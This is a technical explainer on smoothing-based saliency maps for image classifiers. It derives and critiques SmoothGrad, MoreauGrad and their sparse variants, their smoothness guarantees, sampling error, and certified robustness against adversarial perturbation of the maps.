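(1/n) · Σᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)² = (1/n) · Σᵢ gᵢ² − 2ḡ² + ḡ² = (1/n) · Σᵢ gᵢ² − ḡ²

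The middle term is −2ḡ² because the gᵢ average to ḡ. Rearranging gives SmoothGrad-Squared = SmoothGrad² + VarGrad. In the example, these three terms are 1, 0 and 1, respectively.

Whether zero is the right answer for such a pixel depends on the question. Noise patterns ε and −ε are equally likely, so one can pair them in Stein's identity:

∇B(x) = E[(S(x + ε) − S(x − ε)) · ε] / (2σ²)

Averaging removes any effect on the score that is the same whether a pixel is brightened or darkened. If both changes raise the score by the same amount, SmoothGrad gives the pixel zero, even though the score depends on it. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider this a defect because they think a map should reflect a feature's total contribution. They recommend squaring the gradients before averaging so that they cannot cancel.

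That is a fair point, but squaring brings back the problem that smoothing was meant to solve. Take the ripple 0.001·sin(1000x) and the steady trend 0.5x from the discussion of noise in raw gradients. With σ = 0.15, the noise spreads the copies over many crests of the ripple:

| Average over copies | Ripple | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gradient | practically 0 | 0.5 |
| Squared gradient | 0.5 | 0.25 |

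The signed average cancels the ripple, while the squared average gives it a higher score than the trend. Mehrpanah and colleagues derive a formula in which noise damps fast waves in the squared average too, but the ripple is a counterexample, because its squared average settles at 0.5 as σ grows. Their rule for choosing σ rests on this formula, so its derivation is not a good reason to use it, though the rule may still work in practice.

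Averages of squared or absolute gradients are not the gradient of any blurred score, whatever the kernel. Replacing the score S with −S flips the sign of the blurred score's gradient but leaves the squares and absolute values unchanged. A map can both flip sign and stay the same only if it is zero everywhere.

With several pixels, the squared average may not be the gradient of any function. For S = x₁·x₂, it is (x₂² + σ², x₁² + σ²). In a true gradient, the first entry changes with x₂ at the same rate as the second changes with x₁, but here the rates are 2x₂ and 2x₁. The squared average still varies smoothly with the image, at a rate of at most L²/σ, but it can no longer be interpreted as a best linear fit. Taking absolute values after averaging, only to display the map, doesn't cause this problem.

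Seo and colleagues also claim that VarGrad is independent of the gradient. This is true only in the narrow sense that adding a linear function to the score changes the gradient by the same amount everywhere and leaves VarGrad unchanged. VarGrad still depends on how the gradient varies around the image. Seo and colleagues tentatively suggest that higher derivatives have something to do with good explanations, but they did not test this because computing the terms of their series is impractical.

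### Sampling error

The errors of independent copies partly cancel, so averaging the gradients of n copies divides the variance by n and the typical error by √n. For one pixel, the typical error is about √(VarGrad/n), so the gradients already computed for SmoothGrad also provide an error bar. In the three-pixel example, the second pixel's error is √(4.0/50) ≈ 0.28.

For the map as a whole, *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* shows that the variance of a single gradient is at most L², where L is the length of the longest possible gradient. The typical error from averaging n copies is therefore at most L/√n, which for 50 copies is 14% of L, regardless of the number of pixels. But the smoothed gradient can be much shorter than L if the gradients being averaged partly cancel, so the error can be large relative to it. If a pixel's mean gradient is a tenth of its standard deviation,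 the error with 50 copies is larger than the value itself, and bringing it down to a fifth of the value would take 2,500 copies. Hooker and colleagues observed that mean gradients are often small compared with the fluctuations, which may help explain why Bansal and colleagues found pixel values so unstable at 50 copies.

Guaranteeing that the error stays below a limit takes more noisy copies than keeping the typical error below it. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, use Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any average of independent values within a fixed range. If a pixel's gradient always lies between −1 and 1, averaging 738 copies guarantees an error below 0.1 with 95% probability. Doubling the range quadruples the number of copies needed. Binder and colleagues point out that the range depends on the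 size of the network's weights for gradients, but not for one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes relevance scores backwards through the network.

### How far the copies are from the image

In high dimensions, nearly all the noisy copies lie at about the same distance from the original image, rather than clustering close to it. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values. If the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.15 of the pixel range, the squared distance from the image is the sum of 150,528 squared changes that average σ² each. The distance is therefore about σ√d, or 58 times the pixel range, and for nearly every copy it is between 57.9 and 58.5 times the range. Brightening the whole image by 15% of the range would move it just as far.

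SmoothGrad thus averages over a thin shell around the image and almost never samples a point close to it. But along any one direction fixed in advance, a noisy copy typically moves by only 0.15. The input to a first-layer unit whose weight vector has length 1 therefore changes by about 0.15, even though the whole image has moved by 58. This is why the number of pixels does not appear in the bound L/σ, and it may partly explain why networks can often still recognise grainy photographs.

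The small shifts can add up across many units, though, and leave the blurred score far from the original. Given how far the noisy copies lie from the input, the two scores can differ by up to Lσ√d, or 58L here. Raising σ makes the map change more slowly but raises this limit in the same proportion. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* proves that for some functions, the largest gap between the blurred and original functions, multiplied by the fastest rate at which the smoothed gradient changes, is at least a constant times L²√d, whatever the noise level. If a network's score were such a function, no σ would give both a slowly changing map and a blurred score close to the original.

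## How does MoreauGrad work, and how does it differ from SmoothGrad?

Like SmoothGrad, MoreauGrad replaces the class score with a smoother function and takes the gradient of that function. It smooths by searching for a low score near the image, whereas SmoothGrad averages over noise. The smoother function is the Moreau envelope, which is used in optimisation to make a function with kinks differentiable without moving its minima. Roulet and Harchaoui (2020) had already used the envelope's gradient to train deep networks, in *Differentiable Programming à la Moreau*, before Zhang and Farnia used it to explain predictions.

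The Moreau envelope of the class score S at an image x is

S^ρ(x) = min over y of [ S(y) + ‖y − x‖²/(2ρ) ]

The proximal point p is the image, among all images y, that best combines a low class score with closeness to x. The smoothing coefficient ρ sets the penalty on distance from x. A small ρ keeps p near x, and a larger one lets it move further. The MoreauGrad map is the gradient of S^ρ at x, and it approaches the raw gradient as ρ shrinks to zero.

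For the three-pixel image (0.6, 0.5, 0.49) with ρ = 0.01, the proximal point is (0.57, 0.48, 0.489). The score falls from 2.849 at the original image to 2.719 at the proximal point. The distance penalty adds 0.065, so the envelope is 2.784.

### Two ways to read the map

Theorem 1 of Zhang and Farnia gives two formulas for the map:

∇S^ρ(x) = ∇S(p) = (x − p)/ρ

The map is thus the raw gradient at a different image, p. It also equals the step from p to x, divided by ρ.

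The second equality holds because the sum in the brackets is at its minimum at p, so its derivative with respect to y is zero there, which gives ∇S(p) + (p − x)/ρ = 0. For the first equality, a small change in x changes the envelope both directly, through the penalty, and indirectly, by shifting p. The shift in p has no first-order effect because the sum is flat at its minimum. The envelope's gradient is therefore the derivative of the penalty with respect to x with p held fixed, which is (x − p)/ρ.

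In the example, (x − p)/ρ is (0.03, 0.02, 0.001)/0.01 = (3, 2, 0.1), which is indeed the raw gradient at p.

If p lies exactly on a kink, there is no single gradient, and by the theorem, the map belongs to the Clarke subdifferential. Li, So and Ma (2020), in *Understanding Notions of Stationarity in Non-Smooth Optimization*, define this as the set of all weighted averages of the gradients found by approaching the point from different sides. For |x| at zero, this set is the interval from −1 to 1.

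### The algorithm

Zhang and Farnia find the proximal point by gradient descent, with a step size γ:

1. Start at y₀ = x.
2. Compute the raw gradient gₜ = ∇S(yₜ).
3. Set yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − γ·(gₜ + (yₜ − x)/ρ). The first term lowers the class score and the second pulls back towards the original image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then output (y_T − x)/ρ after T updates.

The algorithm's output has the opposite sign to the paper's definition of the map, (x − p)/ρ. In the three-pixel example, the algorithm returns (−3, −2, −0.1). The reversal doesn't affect a heat map of absolute values, but in signed maps, such as those of MNIST digits, it makes evidence for a class appear as evidence against it. Flipping the output's sign corrects this.

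Some algebra on the update rule, which is not in the paper, shows what the loop computes if it stops after T updates. With the sign corrected, the output is

(x − y_T)/ρ = (γ/ρ) · Σₜ (1 − γ/ρ)^(T−1−t) · gₜ, summed from t = 0 to T − 1

This is a weighted sum of the raw gradients at the images along the path, and the latest gradients have the largest weights when the step size is below ρ. After one update, it is the raw gradient at x times γ/ρ. After T updates, the weights add up to 1 − (1 − γ/ρ)^T. With γ = ρ/20, that is 0.64 after 20 updates and more than 0.9999 after 200. Stopping early therefore gives a map that is too small and too close to the raw gradient.

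Each update takes one forward and one backward pass. The example in Zhang and Farnia's public code allows 200 updates for the sparse version of the method, which is four times as much computation as SmoothGrad with 50 copies. The gap in waiting time for a single image is probably larger, because each update starts where the previous one ended, while SmoothGrad's copies can all run at once.

### Weak convexity and the smoothness guarantee

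The theorem assumes that the score is λ-weakly convex. A function is convex if its graph never curves downwards, and λ-weakly convex if adding (λ/2)‖x‖² makes it convex, so λ limits how sharply the score can curve downwards. The distance penalty curves upwards at the rate 1/ρ. If ρ < 1/λ, this exceeds any downward curvature in the score, and the sum of the two has a single lowest point, which gradient descent will find if its steps are small enough. If ρ is larger, the sum may have several low points, and gradient descent may settle in the wrong one.

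Under this condition, Zhang and Farnia prove that moving the image by a distance d changes the map by at most

d / min(ρ, 1/λ − ρ)

The two terms in the minimum come from limits on the envelope's upward and downward curvature. For each fixed y, the bracketed sum is a parabola in x with curvature 1/ρ, and the envelope is the lowest of all these parabolas at each x. It therefore can't curve upwards faster than 1/ρ. Weak convexity limits its downward curvature to 1/(1/λ − ρ).

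Suppose λ = 1. The map can change at a rate of up to 10 at ρ = 0.1, up to 2 at ρ = 0.5, and up to 10 again at ρ = 0.9. In general, the guarantee is tightest at ρ = 1/(2λ), where the maximum rate is 2λ. Unlike SmoothGrad's bound, which keeps improving as the noise grows, MoreauGrad's bound gets looser with more smoothing beyond that point. Renaud, Leclaire and Papadakis (2025), in *On the Moreau Envelope Properties of Weakly Convex Functions*, prove the same bound and call it the sharpest known. They note that some other papers use a looser constant, which comes to 6λ at ρ = 1/(2λ).

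Even the sharp bound promises less than it seems to. Raising ρ flattens the bowls in the score but sharpens its domes. Renaud and colleagues give an equation that explains why:

∂S^ρ/∂ρ = −½ ‖∇S^ρ‖²

As ρ grows, the envelope falls fastest where it is steepest and does not change where it is level. The sides of a bowl sink towards its bottom, while the sides of a dome sink away from its top, making it more pointed. For a twice-differentiable score whose curvature lies between −λ and λ, Renaud and colleagues show that the envelope's curvature lies between −λ/(1 − ρλ) and λ/(1 + ρλ). At ρ = 1/(2λ), these bounds are −2λ and 2λ/3.

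The raw gradient of such a score already changes at a rate of at most λ, so even in the best case, the guarantee for MoreauGrad is twice as loose as the one for no smoothing. The theorem improves on the raw gradient's bound only for scores that curve upwards much more sharply than downwards. MoreauGrad's actual maps may still be smoother than the raw gradient, because the bound describes the worst case.

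### Nobody reported λ

Checking whether a value of ρ satisfies the condition requires knowing λ for the network. Zhang and Farnia do not report measuring λ for any network they used. The appendix of their January 2023 preprint lists "λ = 1" among the settings, but this λ appears to be the smoothing coefficient ρ, since ρ is 1 elsewhere in the paper.

They set ρ to 1 divided by the square root of the average length of a training image, a rule of thumb that gives ρ = 1 for their normalised images. The rule doesn't depend on the network, which seems like a serious weakness. If all of a network's scores are multiplied by 10, it predicts the same classes and the rule still gives ρ = 1, even though λ becomes ten times as large and the permitted range for ρ shrinks to a tenth.

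The scale of the scores also affects the MoreauGrad map. From the definition, the map of 10·S with coefficient ρ is 10 times the map of S with coefficient 10ρ. With SmoothGrad, multiplying the scores by 10 only multiplies the map by 10. In a different setting, Roulet and Harchaoui likewise note that the step size is part of the definition of a Moreau gradient and not a factor one can apply afterwards.

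The other evidence on ρ is visual. Zhang and Farnia show maps for ρ = 0, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. They judge that quality improves from 0 to 1 and can deteriorate when ρ is too large, which they attribute to a harder optimisation problem. This pattern would fit a value of 1/λ somewhat above 1, but it would also fit a proximal point so far from the image that the gradient there has little to do with the image.

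### Convex and concave kinks

The ReLU shows what the method does at a kink. The following results are worked out from the definition and are not in the paper.

For S(x) = max(0, x), the proximal point depends on where x lies. If x is negative, the score is already at its minimum and p = x. If x is between 0 and ρ, the best move is down to the kink, so p = 0. If x is greater than ρ, p = x − ρ. Dividing x − p by ρ gives the map:

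- 0 for x below 0
- x/ρ for x between 0 and ρ
- 1 for x above ρ

The map is x/ρ clipped to between 0 and 1, so the raw gradient's jump becomes a ramp of width ρ. MoreauGrad keeps the exact zeros to the left of the kink, where SmoothGrad gives small positive values. The ramp lies entirely on the side with the higher score because the proximal step never increases the score.

Now suppose the unit lowers the class score, so that S(x) = −max(0, x) and the kink points up instead of down. The proximal point has two candidates. Staying at x on the flat side gives a total of 0. Moving to x + ρ on the falling side gives a score of −x − ρ and a penalty of ρ/2, for a total of −x − ρ/2, which is lower once x exceeds −ρ/2. The envelope is therefore −max(0, x + ρ/2), the original function moved left by ρ/2. The map still jumps from 0 to −1, but at x = −ρ/2 instead of x = 0, and the jump is the same size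 for every ρ.

With σ = 1 and ρ = 1, the maps are:

| x | SmoothGrad, max(0, x) | MoreauGrad, max(0, x) | SmoothGrad, −max(0, x) | MoreauGrad, −max(0, x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 0.24 | 0 | −0.24 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.38 | −1 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.3 | −0.62 | −1 |
| 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.7 | −0.76 | −1 |

The map computed by gradient descent still jumps at x = 0, where the raw gradient does. If the loop starts at x = −0.3, the gradient is zero, so it stays there and outputs 0, although the true proximal point is at 0.7. If it starts just to the right of zero, it moves to x + ρ.

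This doesn't contradict the theorem, because −max(0, x) is not weakly convex for any λ. Its slope drops by 1 at a single point, while the slope of (λ/2)x² rises only gradually, so adding that term can't cancel the drop. A ReLU network's score is also linear between kinks, so a single concave kink rules out every λ, and the score is weakly convex only if it is convex. An ordinary classifier can subtract a hidden unit's output, so there is no reason to expect its score to be convex.

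Optimisation researchers also treat the two cases separately. *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (2018) describes the behaviour of gradient methods on weakly convex problems as well understood, but says that ReLU networks had lacked guarantees. The paper supplies a guarantee for these networks, but only that the limit points are stationary, meaning that zero lies in the Clarke subdifferential there. A stationary point can still be the wrong answer, as x = −0.3 is in the example.

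In the three-pixel example the ReLU has a positive weight, so the kink is convex and the theorem applies. The image (0.6, 0.5, 0.49) is just short of the kink, and moving downhill leads away from it. MoreauGrad therefore returns the raw gradient (3, 2, 0.1) for every ρ, whereas SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 returns about (3, 3.9, 2.0). Just past the kink, at (0.6, 0.5, 0.51), the raw gradient is (3, 6, 4.1), but MoreauGrad with ρ = 0.01 still returns (3, 2, 0.1). At this ρ, the ReLU contributes to MoreauGrad only once x₂ + x₃ exceeds 1.021, and it contributes fully from 1.101.

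Both methods remove the jump between these two images. SmoothGrad roughly averages the two gradients, while MoreauGrad extends the gradient from the low side to the high side. Brightening the third pixel by 0.02 turns the first image into the second and raises the score by 0.042. SmoothGrad's map at the first image predicts a rise of 0.040, and MoreauGrad's predicts 0.002.

### Removing the concave kinks first

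One way to satisfy the assumption is to use a network with smooth activation functions. For CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, Zhang and Farnia trained a ResNet-18 with softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of the ReLU. For ImageNet, they used a pre-trained EfficientNet-b0, whose standard version also has smooth activations. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about how the plain method behaves on ordinary ReLU networks.

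Softplus makes λ finite but not necessarily small. The slope of −log(1 + eˣ) changes at a rate of at most 1/4, so any ρ below 4 is safe. If the weight inside the unit is 10, the function becomes −log(1 + e¹⁰ˣ), the maximum rate rises to 25, and ρ must be below 0.04. A deep network combines many such units, so its limit on ρ is hard to guess without measuring it.

The other way, which Zhang and Farnia call regularised MoreauGrad, is to blur the score with Gaussian noise and then take the Moreau envelope of the blurred score. Step 2 of the loop then replaces gₜ with the average gradient over m noisy copies of yₜ, with fresh noise at every update. With 50 copies per update, 200 updates would take 10,000 gradients. Far fewer copies may be enough, because the loop itself averages over updates. With γ = ρ/20 and one copy per update, the weighted sum in the output has about the same sampling error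 as a plain average of 39 gradients.

Proposition 1 in the MoreauGrad paper gives a constant λ for how weakly convex the blurred score is, but the formula differs between the paper's two versions. If the slope of the score is at most L and the image has d values, λ is L√d/σ in the January 2023 preprint and L/σ in the version published that October at ICCV, a computer vision conference. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the permitted range for ρ is 55 times as wide under the published version as under the preprint.

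The provable bound is L/σ, the same as for SmoothGrad's map. The preprint's extra factor of √d is unnecessary, and *MoreauPruner* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Zhang and Farnia co-wrote, gives a proof that removes it.

The factor √d may have got into the preprint because it is common in this literature. *Gradient-Free Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2022) also states it for Gaussian noise, citing earlier work by Nesterov and Spokoiny. The factor does belong in the bound for noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius u. According to *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization*, that bound is L√d/u and can't be improved by more than a constant factor. Setting u to σ√d, the typical length of Gaussian noise, gives L/σ again.

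### What the Moreau step adds to the noise

The published bound has two consequences that Zhang and Farnia do not draw.

By Theorem 1, the regularised MoreauGrad map is the gradient of the blurred score at the proximal point. SmoothGrad computes the gradient of the same blurred score at x, so regularised MoreauGrad is the SmoothGrad map of a slightly different image. The map's norm is at most L, so the proximal point is at most ρL from x, which is less than σ because ρ < σ/L. For a 224 by 224 colour image with σ = 0.15 of the pixel range, spreading this change evenly would alter each colour value by at most about a tenth of a grey level. SmoothGrad's noisy copies are much farther away, at about 388σ from x.

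The smoothness guarantee doesn't improve on SmoothGrad's L/σ either. With λ = L/σ, the best guarantee for regularised MoreauGrad is 2λ, or 2L/σ. As far as the theory goes, the noise does all of the smoothing. The Moreau step is still useful because its minimisation can include a penalty that makes the map sparse.

There is some experimental evidence on how much the step changes, but it concerns a network's weights, not pixels. Wang and colleagues removed 20% of the language model LLaMA-7B, choosing the parts to remove by multiplying each weight by its gradient. Before any further training, they measured the model's perplexity on WikiText2, where lower is better, and its average accuracy on seven tasks.

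| Gradient used to choose the weights | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 19.09 | 56.60% |
| SmoothGrad | 18.91 | 57.06% |
| MoreauGrad with Gaussian noise | 18.61 | 57.37% |

MoreauGrad did slightly better, but Wang and colleagues had searched for good settings on this same model. I think the table shows only that the two kinds of smoothing perform similarly when both use noise.

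### One chosen image or many random ones

SmoothGrad averages gradients over many randomly perturbed copies of the image, while plain MoreauGrad uses the gradient at one image. The search picks that image because the network gives it a lower score for the class. Plain MoreauGrad adds no noise, so running it twice gives the same map.

MoreauGrad's choice of image is somewhat suspect because an optimiser finds it by making a small change that lowers the class score, which is also how adversarial examples (images altered to fool the network) are made. If ρ is large enough, the network may no longer assign this image, the proximal point p, to the class that the map is supposed to explain. Nothing in the loop keeps the pixels within their valid range. The distance penalty limits these problems, but the user can't tell from ρ alone how far the image has moved. The user can calculate that distance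 by multiplying ρ by the length of the map, and can check the class score at p with one more forward pass.

Unlike SmoothGrad, MoreauGrad has a built-in direction, since it looks for a nearby image with a lower score. There is no obvious reason to prefer this direction. One could instead look for a higher score by maximising S(y) − ‖y − x‖²/(2ρ). Concave kinks would then become ramps and convex kinks would keep their jumps, the reverse of what MoreauGrad does. For max(0, x) with ρ = 1, the higher-score version gives a map value of 1 at x = −0.3, while the lower-score version gives 0.

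This asymmetry arises because SmoothGrad is linear in the model, while MoreauGrad isn't. Linearity means that the map of a sum of two scores is the sum of their maps. In the table of ReLU maps, the functions max(0, x) and −max(0, x) add up to zero, and so do their SmoothGrad maps in every row. Their MoreauGrad maps add up to −0.7 at x = 0.3. Roulet and Harchaoui trace the non-linearity to the definition of the Moreau gradient. The raw gradient solves the same minimisation problem, but with the function replaced by its tangent.

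Linearity matters when people combine maps, as Smilkov and colleagues did when they subtracted one class's map from another's. With SmoothGrad and the same noise for both classes, the result is exactly the map of the difference between the two scores. With MoreauGrad, each class has its own proximal point, so the subtraction combines gradients taken at two different images. To explain the difference between two scores, one should run MoreauGrad on the difference itself. Similarly, for a group of networks whose scores are averaged, one should run it on the average score instead of averaging the networks' maps.

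The two methods also treat flat regions differently. Renaud and colleagues prove that, if the score is weakly convex and ρ < 1/λ, the Moreau gradient is zero exactly where the raw gradient is zero. So when the score has levelled off and the raw map is zero everywhere, MoreauGrad's map is zero too. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a concave kink, so the result doesn't cover it, but at x = 2 the MoreauGrad loop still returns zero because it starts at a point with zero gradient and never moves, whatever the value of ρ. SmoothGrad with σ = 1 gives 0.16 there, because some of the noisy copies land on the slope.

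## How can a smoothed map be made sparse, and does it withstand attack?

SmoothGrad maps have few exact zeros because one noisy copy with a non-zero gradient is usually enough to make the average non-zero. Plain MoreauGrad maps also have few, because a deep network's gradient usually has few exact zeros at the proximal point. Making either map sparse therefore requires an extra rule that sets small values to zero.

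The simplest way to make a smoothed map sparse is to remove every value below a cut-off once the map is finished. Sparse MoreauGrad instead applies a cut-off during its search for the proximal point, and Sparsified SmoothGrad applies one to the gradient map of each noisy copy before averaging. The papers introducing these two methods also claim that the resulting maps are harder to manipulate with tiny changes to the image.

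### Charging for every displaced pixel

Zhang and Farnia add a second penalty to the search, so that the proximal point p is now the image y that minimises

S(y) + ‖y − x‖²/(2ρ) + η · Σᵢ |yᵢ − xᵢ|

The map is still (x − p)/ρ, once the sign is corrected.

The squared penalty is tiny for small moves. With ρ = 1, moving a pixel by 0.001 adds a penalty of only 0.0000005, so even a pixel with a gradient of 0.01 moves a little and gets a non-zero value in the map. The new penalty adds η per unit of movement, however small the move, so a pixel moves only if doing so lowers the score by more than η per unit. A pixel whose gradient is smaller than η stays where it was, and its map value is exactly zero.

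For a pixel that does move, the slopes of the three terms balance at p. If its gradient there is positive, this means

∂S/∂yᵢ(p) = (xᵢ − pᵢ)/ρ + η

so its map value is the gradient minus η. For a negative gradient it is the gradient plus η. The whole map is the raw gradient at the displaced point p, soft-thresholded at η: values of size η or less become zero, and the others move towards zero by η. The appendix of Zhang and Farnia's preprint derives the same relation for the displacement, where the threshold is ρη.

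The algorithm needs only one more step per update. After the usual move, it sets each pixel's displacement from the original image to zero if the displacement is smaller than γη, and otherwise shrinks it by γη. The threshold includes the step size γ because one update moves a pixel by γ times its gradient. A pixel that starts with a gradient below η moves slightly, then returns to its original value in the same update.

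Group-Sparse MoreauGrad divides the image into blocks and penalizes each block's displacement by η times its length (the square root of the sum of squares). If the gradient in a block has length η or less, the method sets the whole block to zero. Otherwise, it multiplies all the block's values by 1 − η/length. The resulting map consists of connected patches instead of scattered dots.

The preprint uses η = 0.005 for the sparse version and η = 0.05 for the group version. The larger number is the milder threshold because a block of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours has 768 values, so a length of 0.05 corresponds to a typical value of only about 0.002. Zhang and Farnia also show maps for η from 0 to 0.015 in the sparse version and from 0 to 0.15 in the group version. The maps become sparser as η grows, and the user chooses its value.

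Because η has the same units as the gradient, a value that suits one network may not suit another, or even every image on the same network. Zhang and Farnia describe the network's outputs as class likelihoods. If these are softmax probabilities, the gradient shrinks as the network becomes more certain. With two classes, and with the gradient of the underlying scores held fixed, it is about 240 times smaller at a probability of 0.999 than at 0.6. A fixed η could therefore produce an empty map for a confident prediction.

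### What the penalty does to a linear score

A linear score has no kinks and no noise, so it shows the effect of the penalty alone. Suppose the weights of four pixels are (0.9, −0.4, 0.05, −0.02). The raw gradient equals these weights at every image. SmoothGrad returns them at any noise level, and plain MoreauGrad returns them for any ρ. With η = 0.1, the sparse versions do not:

| Map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Distance from the gradient |
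|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient, SmoothGrad, plain MoreauGrad | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Sparse MoreauGrad | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Group-sparse, blocks {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 0.81 | −0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Group-sparse, blocks {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.044 | −0.015 | 0.14 |
| Raw gradient with values below 0.1 deleted | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The model uses all four pixels, so the two zeros in the sparse map come from the penalty. Someone who saw only the map could not tell this model from one that ignores pixels 3 and 4. The group version also depends on how the user draws the blocks, since a weak pixel stays nonzero if it shares a block with a strong one.

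Most of the sparse map's error comes from shrinking the large values. Deleting the small values without shrinking the rest gives a map three times closer to the gradient. But shrinking keeps the map continuous, so a value that crosses the threshold grows gradually from zero, whereas with deletion alone it would jump to 0.1.

Small weights can also add up. If 10,000 pixels each had a weight of 0.09, brightening all of them by 0.01 would raise the score by 9, but a threshold of 0.1 would remove them all from the map.

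For a linear score, Sparse MoreauGrad gives the same result as soft-thresholding the raw gradient. The two differ only when the gradient changes between the image and the displaced point that Sparse MoreauGrad finds, as it does in the three-pixel score with one ReLU. At (0.6, 0.5, 0.51), just past the kink, the raw gradient is (3, 6, 4.1), and soft-thresholding it at 0.2 gives (2.8, 5.8, 3.9). Sparse MoreauGrad with ρ = 0.01 and the same threshold gives (2.8, 1.8, 0), because its displaced point lies on the other side of the kink. The third pixel, which ranks second in the soft-thresholded raw gradient, is therefore zero in the Sparse MoreauGrad map.

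### The guarantee does not carry over

Zhang and Farnia state that the sparse and group-sparse maps have the same smoothness guarantee as the plain one, so that moving the image by a distance d changes the map by at most d/min(ρ, 1/λ − ρ). This is false, as an example with two pixels shows. Take

S(y) = 50·(0.1y₁ + y₂)² + 2y₁

with ρ = 1 and η = 1. The score is convex, so λ can be as small as one likes and the guarantee allows the map to change by at most d. At the image (1, 0), the displaced point is (0, 0) and the sparse map is (1, 0). At (1, 0.01), the displaced point is (−0.05, 0.01) and the map is (1.05, 0). The image has moved by 0.01 and the map by 0.05, five times the limit. Other coefficients make the violation as large as one likes. The example also covers the group version, which is identical when every block is a single pixel.

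The gap in the proof is its assumption that soft-thresholding a monotone gradient gives another monotone function. Roughly, a function is monotone if moving the input in one direction never moves the output backwards along that direction. The assumption holds for one pixel but not in general for several. Here the penalty keeps the second pixel fixed, so the first makes the whole adjustment.

In this example the map can exceed its limit only over very small distances, so the failure may be harmless in practice. But it means that the evidence for Sparse MoreauGrad's robustness comes from experiments.

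### How to attack a saliency map

An attacker tries to scramble the map by changing the image too slightly for anyone to notice, while keeping the predicted class the same. This is most worrying when people act on the highlighted region. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, give the example of a skin image, where an altered map could lead a doctor to examine the wrong part of the lesion even though the diagnosis is unchanged.

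The attack used in the MoreauGrad tests comes from *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019). It first identifies the pixels with the highest values in the original map. Starting from a random point near the image, it takes gradient steps that lower the total map value of those pixels, while staying within a fixed Euclidean distance of the original image. If a step would change the predicted class, the attack halves the step until the class stays the same. It restarts from several other random points to make it less likely to get stuck in a local minimum.

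A map that changes under such an attack may not be wrong. The raw gradient is still the exact derivative at the altered image. The predicted class stays the same, but the scores and the features behind them may have changed a great deal. If the network responds to different pixels in the altered image, a faithful map should change too. Attack tests therefore measure only how steady a map is.

### Voting for the top pixels

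Levine and colleagues introduced Sparsified SmoothGrad, which takes the absolute gradient for each noisy copy, sets the largest fraction τ of the values to 1 and the rest to 0, and then averages these maps. With τ = 0.1, a pixel's final value is the share of noisy copies in which its absolute gradient ranked in the top tenth.

Despite the name, the final map is not necessarily sparse. A pixel is exactly zero only if it falls outside the top tenth in every copy. A pixel with a 0.1% chance of reaching the top tenth in each copy has a 95% chance of staying at zero over 50 copies, but only a 0.03% chance over 8,192.

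The reason for voting is that it allows a certificate, meaning a proven lower limit on how many of the top K pixels stay in the top K under any change to the image up to a given size r. It depends on a fact about Gaussian noise. If a share h of the noisy copies votes for a pixel, then moving the image by r changes Φ⁻¹(h) by at most r/σ, where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the corresponding point on the normal curve. One pixel may fall while another rises, so pixel i must stay above pixel j if

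Φ(Φ⁻¹(hᵢ) − 2r/σ) ≥ hⱼ

With σ = 0.2 and r = 0.03, a pixel with 60% of the votes is guaranteed to stay ranked above every pixel with at most 48%.

Levine and colleagues turn this into a count by finding the largest i such that the pixel ranked i must stay above the one ranked 2K − i. Suppose K = 100 and the pixel ranked 60 must stay above the one ranked 140. If fewer than 60 of the top 100 pixels remained in the top 100, at least 41 new pixels would have to replace the others, and at least one of them would come from rank 141 or below. That pixel would have to overtake one of the original top 60, which is impossible, so at least 60 of the top 100 must remain.

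These formulas assume infinitely many copies. With a finite number q, each share has an error of up to

c = √(ln(2n/(1 − P))/(2q))

where n is the number of values in the image and P is the probability with which the guarantee holds. For a 224 by 224 colour image and P = 0.95, 50 copies give c = 0.395. A pixel would then need a lead of at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the certificate is useless. Levine and colleagues use 8,192 copies, which reduces c to 0.031 but takes 164 times as much computation as SmoothGrad with 50.

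Even with that many copies, ordinary SmoothGrad got almost no guarantee. Levine and colleagues applied the same theorem to averages of absolute and squared gradients, after scaling each gradient so that its largest value was 1. For squared gradients, the best certificate was 0.00023 of K, or about 7 of the top 30,000 values. A likely reason is that a few huge values leave all the others close to zero after scaling, with gaps smaller than the sampling error. One of the paper's variants, which keeps graded values instead of ones and zeros, supports this explanation. Its certificate is nearly vacuous unless it also caps the top 1% of values, but with the cap it does almost as well as the full vote.

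Levine and colleagues plot the certificates for Sparsified SmoothGrad on 64 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, with K set to a fifth of the values and r = 0.03 for brightness between 0 and 1. The guarantees are clearly better than vacuous, but they cover only tiny changes. Because r is the Euclidean length of the change over the whole image, 0.03 is only enough to change 58 of the 150,528 colour values by one grey level each.

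The theorem also limits how far an individual pixel's rank can fall, based on its median rank across copies. With σ = 0.2, r = 0.03 and 8,192 copies, a pixel that ranks in the top tenth in at least half of the copies must stay within roughly the top 31%.

The same paper tested real attacks on CIFAR-10 with the capped variant, which has a useful certificate. It held up much better than SmoothGrad, but no better than averaging squared gradients over the same number of copies, which has practically no certificate. The certificate gives only the robustness that can be proved, and Levine and colleagues call it loose for the larger attacks. The attacker also worked on a separately trained network with softplus units, and a direct attack on the explained network might have done more damage.

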